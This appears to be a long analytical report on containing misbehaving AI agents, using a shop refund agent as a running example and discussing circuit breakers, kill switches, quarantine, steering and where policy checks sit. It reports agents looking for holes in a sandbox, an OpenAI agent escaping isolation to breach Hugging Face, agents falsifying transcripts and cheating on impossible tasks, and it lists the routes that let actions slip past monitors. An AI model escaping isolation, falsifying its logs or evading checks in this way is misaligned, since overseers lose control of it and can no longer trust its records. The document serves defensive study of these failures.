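A patient attacker could stay below the breaker's hourly limit by making 19 refunds of $499 an hour, which would lose the shop $9,481 an hour. The daily limit of $2,000 caps that loss. If the agent makes 60 refunds a day averaging $25 each, it refunds $1,500 on an ordinary day. The daily limit allows about 80 such refunds, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the shop would see a false stop now and then, particularly after Christmas.

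Even so, an attacker could take the $500 difference between an ordinary day's total and the limit every day, or about $15,000 a month. A tighter limit would reduce this loss but cause more false stops. The behavioural baseline or an accountant has to catch such losses, because no breaker can distinguish them from normal business.

The limit on customer records works in the same way. An attacker who got past every other control could collect at most 40 customers' details in any hour. The shop may recover some of the refunds, but it can't make leaked addresses private again.

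### From throttling to a full stop

The shop doesn't have to choose between leaving the agent alone and shutting it down. Suppose that a false alarm costs C, that missing real trouble costs L, and that the chance of real trouble is p. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which works out as

p > C / (C + L)

A cheap response therefore makes sense on weak evidence. Taking L as $10,000, with invented but plausible costs for a false alarm, the shop might set these thresholds:

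| Response | What the agent can still do | Cost of a false alarm | Worthwhile if the chance of trouble is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling to one refund every ten minutes | Everything, at about its normal pace | $10 | 0.1% |
| Human approval | Propose refunds for a person to release | $100 | 1% |
| Read-only access | Look up orders and draft replies | $300 | 3% |
| Full stop | Nothing | $1,000 | 9% |

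The calculation makes throttling look better than it is, because it assumes that each response prevents the whole loss. A throttled agent could still refund almost $3,000 in an hour. Read-only access can also leak data. An agent can put a customer's address into the URL of a web page it fetches, which sends the address to an outside server. A read-only restriction should therefore treat requests to unfamiliar sites as writes.

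CrowdStrike's kill switch has no such steps. Daniel Bernard, the company's chief business officer, told CNBC that the choice is "very binary" (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*). A person decides whether to cut the agent off and whether to reinstate it.

OpenAI took a milder approach with its long-running model. The company says its monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Pausing does little harm, so the monitor can be sensitive. But the user is not always the right person to decide. In case B, the alert would go to the manager who wanted an empty queue, who might well let the model continue. Someone who didn't give the instruction should make that decision.

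### Quarantine, layer by layer

A tripped circuit breaker may stop only one kind of action, while quarantine cuts off the whole agent. An agent has several connections, and some stay open after others close.

Model access is usually the quickest to cut, because many companies route their agents' requests through one gateway. Without a model, the harness receives no new tool calls, so the agent can make no new decisions. But anything it has already started carries on, such as a script that runs without the model. If the hidden text in case A made the agent set up a rule that forwards the shop's mail to an outside address, the mail server will keep forwarding mail after the agent has stopped.

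The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials. Many services issue access tokens that remain valid until they expire, so disabling the agent's account may leave a script with a working token for another hour. The refund system therefore has to reject the token, for example by checking a list of revoked tokens at every request. Investigators also need to look for credentials that the agent created or found. Revoking the credentials OpenAI had issued would not have disabled the ones its agents obtained when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

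Blocking network traffic from the agent's host stops leftover scripts there from reaching other systems. The host should stay on, because switching it off erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of a running script. If the host is a virtual machine, the shop can freeze it and copy its memory and disk. Freezing it doesn't undo a forwarding rule on another machine, though.

Many agents also keep notes between sessions. A hijacked agent may have saved the attacker's instruction in them, perhaps as a reminder to copy every reply to a certain address. A restarted agent would read the note and be compromised again without any new email. The shop should copy the notes for its investigators and restore a version from before the email arrived. If the shop uses information-flow labels, it can find the later notes that drew on untrusted mail and keep the other later notes.

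An agent may hand parts of its work to sub-agents with their own model sessions. These keep running when the parent is stopped, and the shop can stop them too only if it has recorded which agent started which or given them all one identifier. Agents with no connection to the first may also share its fault. In case A, these are the agents that read the same email, and in case B, the agents with the same instructions. Requiring human approval for their actions may be enough until someone has checked them.

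When stopping an agent that runs on a capable model, it seems safer to cut off the model first and everything else within seconds, before any scripts the agent left running can do much. An agent that loses its credentials but keeps its model may try to get round the loss, much as OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a system for the first of these cuts on 9 November 2026, two months after it had taken about two and a half hours to stop a misbehaving training run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job which uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop any of them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and CIOL, a technology news site, explain how it works:

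1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for a unique identifier. If the job involves agents, OpenAI requires a link to an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the job is safe to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has authorisation, and generates output only if it does.
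4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated. Engines then refuse all its requests, whichever model the job asks for.

The last step doesn't depend on the job's own code, so neither a bug in that code nor a model that had altered it could prevent the stop. Raj reports that OpenAI decided against building the stop into each job, because many teams write research jobs and change them often. The inference layer has only a few code paths, which are much the same everywhere. Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor to be small for similar reasons.

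The stop takes at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the delay comes from a caching layer, which the volume of requests makes necessary. A cache stores recent answers so that an engine doesn't have to request them each time. An engine that received permission just before the stop order presumably keeps using it until the stored answer expires. The survey of authorisation architectures warned about this reuse of old decisions, although here it has a firm time limit. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

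Control Room fails closed, meaning the engines refuse all requests while it is unavailable. An agent therefore can't escape the stop by attacking the service. But a fault in Control Room can also halt OpenAI's research, so the company built it to keep working when other systems fail. In early November the fail-closed rule covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

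CIOL notes that the research process may keep running after a stop. It can no longer get output from OpenAI's engines, but scripts, open connections and files on other machines remain as they were. Control Room also does not govern other providers' models. In the September incident, the agent had found a way to reach an external chatbot, and a process with such a route could still get text from it after a stop. Closing that route requires controls at the network layer.

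A job could also escape if a person or agent ran a model on an engine that never asks for authorisation. OpenAI continuously checks for such engines, and agents carry out some of these checks. CIOL points out that the company has published no independent assessment of possible ways round the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models that outside customers use. OpenAI serves those from more centralised systems, where it could already take a model offline. Taking a model offline is much blunter than stopping one job, and a customer such as the shop would not want OpenAI to do it because of one refund agent. The shop can build a small version of Control Room by sending all its agents' requests through a gateway that requires an identifier for each agent.

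### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft cut

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, launched on 3 November 2026, works at the same layer as Control Room but in a customer's company. It is part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors the agents a company runs. According to CrowdStrike's press release, the switch stops a running agent, prevents it from restarting on chosen machines, and removes its access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and an audit log records the action.

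According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch can so far only block an agent's route to its models, through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected one from another company. Controls for laptops and servers, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers are still in development, and CrowdStrike has not said when it will be able to stop an agent on the machine where it runs. The company's blog post (CrowdStrike, 2026) likewise describes the launch as control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment later.

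Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, reports that Microsoft advises companies to treat agents as insiders. Microsoft is adding continuous risk scores to Project Perception, one of its security systems, along with controls that grant access for one task at a time and restrict access further as an agent's risk rises. According to Rayani (2026), in *What’s new in Microsoft Security*, Microsoft's November updates also strengthen least privilege, the practice of giving each user or program only the access it needs. On Windows 11, Microsoft also offers Execution Containers, which confine an agent on its host machine according to a policy.

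| Control | Layer it cuts | What triggers it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Model output for one job | A researcher or a monitor | The research process and its scripts |
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, as launched | Model access through a gateway | An administrator | Programs already running on the host |
| Microsoft's dynamic permissions | Access to data and services | A rising risk score | The agent's reasoning, within its remaining access |
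| Microsoft's Execution Containers | The host | A policy set in advance | Whatever the policy allows |

CrowdStrike's switch would stop the hijacked refund agent from making decisions but leave the forwarding rule in place. It would also miss an agent that bypassed the gateway, for example by using a small model on an employee's laptop. Microsoft's controls might cut off the refund agent's access to the customer table before anyone at the shop had read the alert, if the risk score rose in time. The agent would keep its model, though, and could look for another way to get the data. The shop would be better off with both companies' controls.

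Apart from those triggered by a score or a monitor, these tools don't determine when to act. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it", and that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. That is a fair criticism of a switch that waits for an administrator, but it applies less to a cap on refunds, which works without anyone first identifying a faulty agent.

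### Evidence and restart

The practices NIST and its two partner agencies published in October 2026 cover shutdown, evidence and a verified restart. These aims can conflict. The fastest shutdown may destroy evidence, and a business losing customers will want to restart before anyone has examined the evidence.

The shop can ease the first conflict by collecting most of the evidence while the agent is working normally. If the gateway records every prompt, tool call and verdict outside the agent's reach, an emergency stop loses only what was in the machine's memory. The records would include the rejected calls that the agencies want preserved, such as the refused export in case A, which shows what the attacker wanted.

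Restarting is riskier than it looks, even for ordinary software. In an incident described on OpenAI's status page, a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, which disrupted OpenAI's models for about 30 minutes.

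A refund agent could easily repeat this. Suppose the breaker stays open for three hours while the agent queues 40 refunds and the shop's staff pay some of those customers by hand. Closing the breaker would release the whole queue, including the duplicates. The shop should discard the queue and restart the agent from the current order records.

A verified restart at the shop might go as follows:

1. Find the cause and repair it. In case A, this means removing the email and any notes that came from it. In case B, it means changing the instruction and adding the order check.
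2. Replay the original email or instruction many times in a copy of the systems, since the model may respond differently each time. Thirty clean runs would suggest that the fault recurs in fewer than about one run in ten.
3. Issue new credentials, and restore the agent's notes from before the incident.
4. Put the breaker into a half-open state, with perhaps five refunds an hour, none above $50, and a person reviewing each one.
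5. Raise the limits in stages as the behaviour stays close to the baseline.

OpenAI reports taking a similar course with its long-running model. After the model misbehaved, the company paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored access for a limited group.

### The argument over a single off switch

Lawmakers have taken up the idea of an off switch, mostly for much larger systems. In summer 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which, as Subin reports, would require AI companies to build shutdown capabilities into their models. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order directing a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI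 agents*.

Critics of the US bill argue that an emergency stop is too complicated to implement across many systems, data centres and complex models. The same objection, that no single switch exists, came up in the UK over an amendment that failed to pass. It is a strong objection to a switch for a whole model. Copies of a popular model run in many places for many customers, and if the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy that no company can recall. A working switch would also cut off hospitals and banks that use the model, so officials would hesitate to use it against one agent.

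A smaller switch is enough for containment. Control Room stops one job by its identifier while the other jobs continue. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists commercial products that work at this scale. Straiker's product can suspend one agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and JetStream Security's can disable an agent without disturbing a company's other AI work. Trust3 AI's product can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

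Narrowing the stop also makes it easier to justify. If stopping every agent at the shop would cost $20,000 in lost business, then by the earlier formula it is worthwhile only when the chance of a $10,000 loss is above 67%, and by then it may be too late. Stopping only the refund agent costs $1,000 and is worthwhile once that chance is above about 9%.

Stopping one agent works only if each agent has its own identity. If five refund agents log in through one shared account, the shop can't revoke access for one without stopping the other four, and it may not be able to tell which of them sent the customer table. If the fault is in something the agents share, such as the model, the shop has to stop them all, which it can do from one list if it has recorded which model and instructions each agent uses. Neither measure would reach an agent that had already copied itself to a computer outside the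 shop's control, and the critics of a single switch are right about that case.

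## The case for relying more on steering, training and narrower access

In the earlier example, stopping only the refund agent still costs the shop about $1,000 and keeps customers waiting. Some people who accept that agents need containment therefore want to use it less often. They would correct an agent while it works, train the model to attempt less harm, or give the agent so little access that a harmful attempt does little damage.

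### Steering an agent back to its task

The security company Check Point wants every agent to have a kill switch, but only as a last resort, according to the Finnish technology news site ETN. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, Check Point thinks the stop should be immediate and automatic, because no person can react fast enough. But it believes that agents far more often meet an obstacle and try too hard to finish their task, for instance by deleting files. Stopping such an agent also ends its useful work, such as a half-finished software migration, so Check Point would block the dangerous step and offer the agent a safe way to continue.

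Check Point also warns that if controls interrupt work too readily, users will look for ways round them. Staff at the shop might start pasting customers' emails into a private chatbot, where no policy kernel checks anything. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one guard interrupted 2.6% of ordinary runs, and 91.7% of all the runs it interrupted, mostly attacks, still reached a safe outcome. A stricter checklist interrupted 24.7% of ordinary runs, and only 64.6% of all the runs it interrupted reached a safe outcome.

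In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without any security. ETN gives no figures, and the experiments took place in a research setting. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports the design and results of a similar comparison.

Their system stores prompts, tool inputs and tool results as database records and tracks which records each value came from. In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. While looking for a verification code in the user's email, the agent reads a planted instruction to buy diet pills. The policy requires the product number to come from the user's order history, so the system blocks the purchase. It sends the agent the failed rule, an explanation and the names of the records that hold the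 right data. The agent writes a new request using those records, and the system checks that too.

Summers and colleagues tested how much the message helps on AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks where Kairos lost much of its utility. They gave an agent running Alibaba's Qwen3 235B the same policies each time and changed only the response to a violation.

| Response to a violation | Attack success | Change in task success from no defence |
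|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | About 0% | −36.2% |
| Say only that the agent violated a policy | About 0% | −10.5% |
| Give the failed rule and the right sources | About 0% | +6.5% |

The changes appear to be in percentage points, since Summers and colleagues conclude from the first change that most runs violated a policy at least once. These were hijacking attacks, for which Check Point would stop the agent at once. Here stopping it added no safety, because the policies blocked the harmful calls whatever the agent did next.

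*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) gives further evidence that a hijacked agent can recover. The study examined 111 runs in which Qwen3 models had obeyed a planted instruction, and regenerated the harmful step after each of four interventions. A plain-language reminder worked better than adjusting the model's internal activity.

However, Summers and colleagues used a standard attack that did not adapt to their defence. A language model wrote most of their policies for each task, and some were so strict that they lowered one model's task success on AgentDojo. A detailed message could also help an attacker, because the refund agent might repeat the explanation in its reply to the person who planted the instruction, who could then improve the instruction.

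A blocked agent may also try something worse, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it looked for a hole in its sandbox. Airlock Digital, which sells software that blocks any action a company has not approved, cites this risk as a reason for steering. According to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026), the software returns the reason for a refusal, along with an alternative if an administrator has supplied one.

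Small tests are encouraging. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports 31 cases in which an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, and in none did it switch to a different unsafe call. With so few cases, the true rate of such switches could still be nearly one in ten. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 cases the agent went on to complete an authorised one. But the guard also wrongly blocked nine legitimate actions, and the agent recovered none of them.

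Advocates of containment object to steering that relies on a model's judgement. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* describes such guardrails as "one guessing system trying to police another". The objection is fair if a model alone decides whether each action fits the task, but much weaker when written rules make the decision and steering only follows a refusal. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested rules written in Lean on five models. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Adding feedback to a refusal, rather than refusing alone, raised task success for four of the five models and reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls.

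Fewer repeated attempts would also mean fewer needless stops from a circuit breaker that counts refusals. In *OSGuard* (2026), the guardrail blocks an action before it runs and gives the agent its reasons, and the agent proposes a revised action. The shop could allow such a revision after each of the first two refusals and stop the agent at the third. An attempt to export the customer table should stop it at once, since no ordinary refund requires one. The shop would then apply Check Point's distinction based on the action, without working out why the agent attempted it.

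Some requests have no safe version, so the message should also let the agent refuse. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tells the agent to refuse if no revision would make the action safe, and otherwise to propose a new call, which the guardrail checks again. The agent in Case B may also need a way to report a problem, an idea that Wiser Human's *Can we steer AI models toward safer actions* borrows from the management of insider risk among employees. A refund agent that can tell someone the queue won't be clear by the weekend has less reason to skip look-ups.

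### Training the model to make fewer attempts

OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment and security measures as reinforcing one another. Alignment means training a model to act as its developers and users intend. If the refund agent attempts a forbidden action in one run in 1,000, and the policy kernel misses one such attempt in 50, one harmful action gets through in every 50,000 runs. Training that removed 90% of the attempts would reduce this to one in every 500,000.

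That calculation assumes the kernel would miss the same share of the remaining attempts. The kernel might miss a larger share, because training probably removes the most obvious misconduct first, and what remains may look more like normal work.

Models differ greatly in how easily attackers can hijack them. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety training may not explain the whole gap, but the gap matters when choosing a model. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred hostile emails would succeed is 39% at the lower rate and nearly 100% at the higher one.

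A resistant model can also keep the circuit breaker from detecting an attack. If the model ignores a planted instruction, it never makes the forbidden call, so the breaker has no refusal to count and the attacker can keep trying. The shop would need another signal, such as a count of emails containing hidden text.

Other training can make a model less safe. *RAIL Guard* suggests that training GPT-5.3 for agentic coding may have made it more likely to run tools in general, including unsafe ones.

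There is good evidence that some safety training carries over to new situations. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They trained models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they still found misbehaviour when they searched harder. The models also behaved better when they recognised a test, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

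Resistance to attackers seems to carry over less well. In January 2025, NIST reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but that new attacks developed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often. Models have improved a great deal since then, but attackers can still look for weaknesses particular to each new model.

Advocates of containment reply that training makes misbehaviour less frequent but does not limit the damage when it happens. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* notes that some companies admit prompt injection may never be solved. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* describes a test in which a security company told five frontier models to cheat. A single fixed policy on their tool calls cut successful cheating by about 79%. Such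 a policy still works when training has failed and the model is trying to misbehave, though in this test about a fifth of the cheating got through.

Unlike OpenAI, the shop rents its model, so it can choose a more resistant one but usually cannot change how the provider trains it. Security executives quoted by Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, conclude that businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. But the two approaches can be combined. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, called for strong model alignment, safety testing and security controls together.

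### Giving the agent less to misuse

The fullest official case for narrower access is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simpler automation would do or whether the task is worth doing at all. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

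The refund agent handles money and personal data, so on a strict reading it would not qualify. The shop could make the agent's job safer by following the Agents Rule of Two, which McKerchar describes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Under the rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change things outside itself. The refund agent does all three, so the shop would have to take one away.

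| What the shop takes away | The new job | What hidden text could still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Customers choose an order and a reason from a form | Nothing, because customers can't write free text |
| Sensitive access | The agent sees only the order of the customer who wrote | An undeserved refund for that order |
| Outside changes | The agent drafts refunds and replies, and a person releases them | A bad draft |

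The form would leave the agent with so little to do that an ordinary program could replace it, which the agencies would probably welcome. Drafting would keep the agent more useful, because it could still read the complaint, find the order and prepare the refund, but only a staff member's account could send the money. In case B, the manager would find 200 drafts waiting and no money sent. The agencies also insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself.

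A person would need two hours a day to review 60 refunds at two minutes each, and someone who approves that many may stop reading them carefully. The shop could require approval only for refunds above $50 and pay smaller ones after a day's delay. The existing breaker limits the agent to 20 refunds an hour, so it could issue at most $1,000 an hour without approval, and the shop would have a day to cancel those refunds.

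The delay also makes a slow detector more useful. If the shop had held all its refunds for a day, it could have cancelled the four that went out before the cumulative-sum alarm sounded. Emails need stricter treatment because the shop can't retrieve a leaked address, so a person might have to approve any reply that draws on another customer's records.

Advocates of containment can fairly reply that narrow access works only if something enforces it. An agent meant only to draft can still act if it can run a script that reaches the payment system. In a similar example from the agencies, an organisation grants broad access at start-up to an outside component of a customer-support agent. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore recommend a policy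 decision point that checks every request, along with behavioural baselines, rate limits and isolation, which together cover most of the containment measures described so far.

Narrower access also limits some agents more than their users will accept. A coding agent without a shell can do little testing, and an office assistant still has to read widely. For those agents, the organisation would have to rely more on labels, held actions and a fast stop.

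The agencies suggest starting with little autonomy and increasing it in stages. If the refund agent only drafted refunds for its first month, the shop would have a record of which ones staff released, corrected or rejected. It could build the first behavioural baseline from the released refunds and use the rejected ones to find rules missing from the policy kernel.

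## Does every action really pass the check?

If a refund bypasses the policy check, the shop's $500 limit cannot stop it and a circuit breaker cannot count it. Advocates of a policy kernel agree that no action should bypass it, but they put the check in different places. Brooker puts it at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and Uchibeke puts it in the harness. Tether monitors requests to the operating-system kernel, and Kairos surrounds the virtual machine the agent runs in.

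### Fifteen action paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how much each placement covers. It lists 15 action paths and eight placements, predicts which placement checks which path, and tests those predictions by running real products. Several placements involve a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agent.

| Placement | What the check can read | Paths it should check |
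|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 0 |
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | The content of each request | 1 |
| The same, with other outgoing traffic blocked | The content of each request | 1, plus 1 blocked |
| The same, with local tool servers routed through the gateway | The content of each request | 3, plus 1 blocked |
| The harness's own permission checks | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
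| Harness checks plus a gateway | Tool name, arguments, session and request content | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | Argument values | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

The next table compares the fullest gateway design with the harness and the operating-system kernel. "Blocked" means a network filter stops the action without consulting any policy. "Depends" means the result varies with how the operator has connected the parts.

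| Action path | Gateway | Harness | Operating-system kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only changes the harness's memory | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| File or network operation by the harness's own tools | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Program started by the harness | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| Helper program on the same machine | Missed | Missed | Checked |
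| Remote tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool server, through pipes | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool server, through another local channel | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job left with a scheduler | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | Missed | Missed | Checked |
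| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Checked |

Five of these paths escape every placement above the operating-system kernel:

1. The harness's own tools can open a file or connection directly. No request travels to a gateway, and the harness has no separate step at which to inspect the operation.
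2. A helper program on the same machine can act for the agent or pass its message on. The agent's contact with the helper crosses neither the gateway nor the harness's check.
3. A scheduler runs the agent's job later, outside the harness. The mail-forwarding rule in case A works in much the same way.
4. A process can keep running after the harness has approved and finished the call that started it. Nothing above the operating-system kernel checks what the process does next.
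5. A tool server can send a request back to the harness, for example to ask for output from the model. The checks cover calls going the other way.

The first of these is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give the file-editing tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example, and they accept that these edits involve a tool call. A harness that examines the call before running the tool could identify the file the agent is trying to edit, even if it can't observe the file operation itself.

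For the other four, combining a gateway with harness checks gives the operator more information about the same actions but doesn't cover any new paths. Blocking network traffic does close the direct connections that harness checks miss.

### Why the operating-system kernel sees most and understands least

Tool calls, scripts and leftover processes all need system calls to open a file or a network connection, so a check in the operating-system kernel can cover almost everything. It misses only tools that work entirely in the harness's memory and scheduled jobs whose eventual actions never reach a point it monitors.

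But the operating-system kernel can't identify a refund. It can record that a process contacted the payment system, but it can't distinguish a $38 refund from a $499 one. Its records don't show which tool or session an action belongs to, and they include activity from every unrelated program on the machine. The shop could use the kernel to stop the agent from opening a file of customer records by any route, but not to check that an order exists.

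Counting paths can also understate how much protection a gateway gives. If the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway, and the agent never holds the payment credentials, every refund has to go through the gateway even if the agent has 15 ways to act. This arrangement follows NIST's advice to put the enforcement point close to whatever it protects. It works well for the refund agent but badly for a coding agent, which can do much of its damage to files on its own machine without going through a gateway.

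### What the tests found

The test used a fixed set of 15 actions, which do not correspond one to one with the 15 paths. Toyoda and colleagues replayed them through a real harness called Pi, without a model, so every run was identical. Before each run, their software issued an action that the policy had to refuse, and it started the run only after the refusal appeared in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that missed everything.

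A separate sensor recorded activity that reached the operating-system kernel. The researchers treated the control's own log as unverified and compared it with the sensor's record to decide whether each action had been checked, bypassed or blocked. If the log showed a refusal, the sensor's record had to confirm that the action had not happened.

Harness checks and a gateway together examined all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or read credentials, took effect without any check. The researchers also tested ActPlane, the only product in their survey that enforces policy in the operating-system kernel. It allowed six actions, refused one and missed the seven tool calls and one network message of a kind it does not monitor.

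From its position in the system, ActPlane should have checked every path in the test. It did not, because this kind of product can detect an event only where its developers have installed a hook. The harness and gateway covered the seven tool calls, ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions, and the network block stopped both direct connections in other runs. Together, these controls would have dealt with all 15 actions, although nobody ran them together.

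The evidence is weaker than the tables suggest. The 15 actions used only four paths: direct operations by the harness's tools, direct network connections, remote tool servers and local tool servers reached through pipes. The researchers judged the other 11 paths, including every one marked "depends", by analysis alone. They drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, so it may be incomplete. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the Linux versions they tried. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

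Most products sit where coverage is narrow. Gateways are the largest group in the survey, and Progent, CaMeL and FIDES all run inside the harness process, so their good results on AgentDojo apply only to actions that reach them. The placements tested did not include a monitor around a virtual machine, as in Kairos.

### ActPlane's answer

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent write the rules, to try to supply the meaning that the operating-system kernel lacks. The researchers collected 2,116 statements from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of these, 1,361 told an agent what to do or not to do, and the researchers judged that the kernel could enforce 607 of those.

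Many of the instructions leave out something the rule needs. "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't name the command that runs the tests, but an agent working on the project can find it. The agent can then write a rule that stops a commit unless that command has succeeded since the last change to the code. ActPlane enforces the rule with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. Like Tether, it uses labels to track where data has been. When it stops an action, it gives the agent the reason.

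An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones. ActPlane therefore loads the operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but not loosen those it inherited. Sub-agents inherit them too. Zheng and colleagues offer safety guarantees only for the operator's rules, and treat the agent's own rules as an aid for an agent that is trying to comply. Protection against a compromised agent therefore still depends on the operator writing good rules in advance.

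The researchers tested ActPlane on 190 recorded runs based on 38 rules. In the runs that broke a rule, the forbidden action came from a direct tool call, a script or a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three controls that worked on prompts or tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those hidden in scripts or files. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 runs that broke no rule, nearly always because the agent that translated the rules had made one too broad. Letting that agent revise its rules once raised detection to 95%, but it had seen the missed violations first, so the rate on new ones would probably be lower.

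A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Before each task began, another AI agent wrote the operator's rules from the task description. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 failures included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes made inside a separate service, such as a database. For the changes inside a service, the right rule existed, but ActPlane had no hook where the change happened.

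That is a serious limit for the shop, because a refund is a change inside the payment service. ActPlane seems much better suited to coding agents, and its overhead is low enough for that use. It slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9%, and the largest slowdown was 8.4%, on a heavy software build.

### The breach of Hugging Face

ActPlane's guarantees assume that the agent can't take control of the machine's operating system. On 9 July 2026, an OpenAI agent gained administrator control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. It could then have tampered with any check running inside that machine.

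The agent was taking part in a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test environment was meant to isolate agents from the internet, and it did block direct connections. But the agents needed some supporting services to do their work, and they reached the internet through one of them. OpenAI had already found agents misusing this service and repaired it on 5 and 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route.

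METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

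None of the placements above would clearly have prevented this. A check in the harness or the operating-system kernel could have recorded each contact with the supporting service, but that contact was allowed, and the harm came from what the service then did for the agents. A monitor around a virtual machine has the same problem if it permits the connection without examining what the service can reach. The service has to be either inside the monitored boundary or treated as untrusted.

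The investigation also supports comparing logs with an independent record made outside the agents' reach. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale, so that the command shown was not the one that ran. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and an independent record would help settle the matter.

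Hugging Face had such a record of its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its anomaly detection flagged the intrusion and that its analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later found stolen credentials among files the agents had left elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, which helped the companies recognise that they were investigating the same incident.

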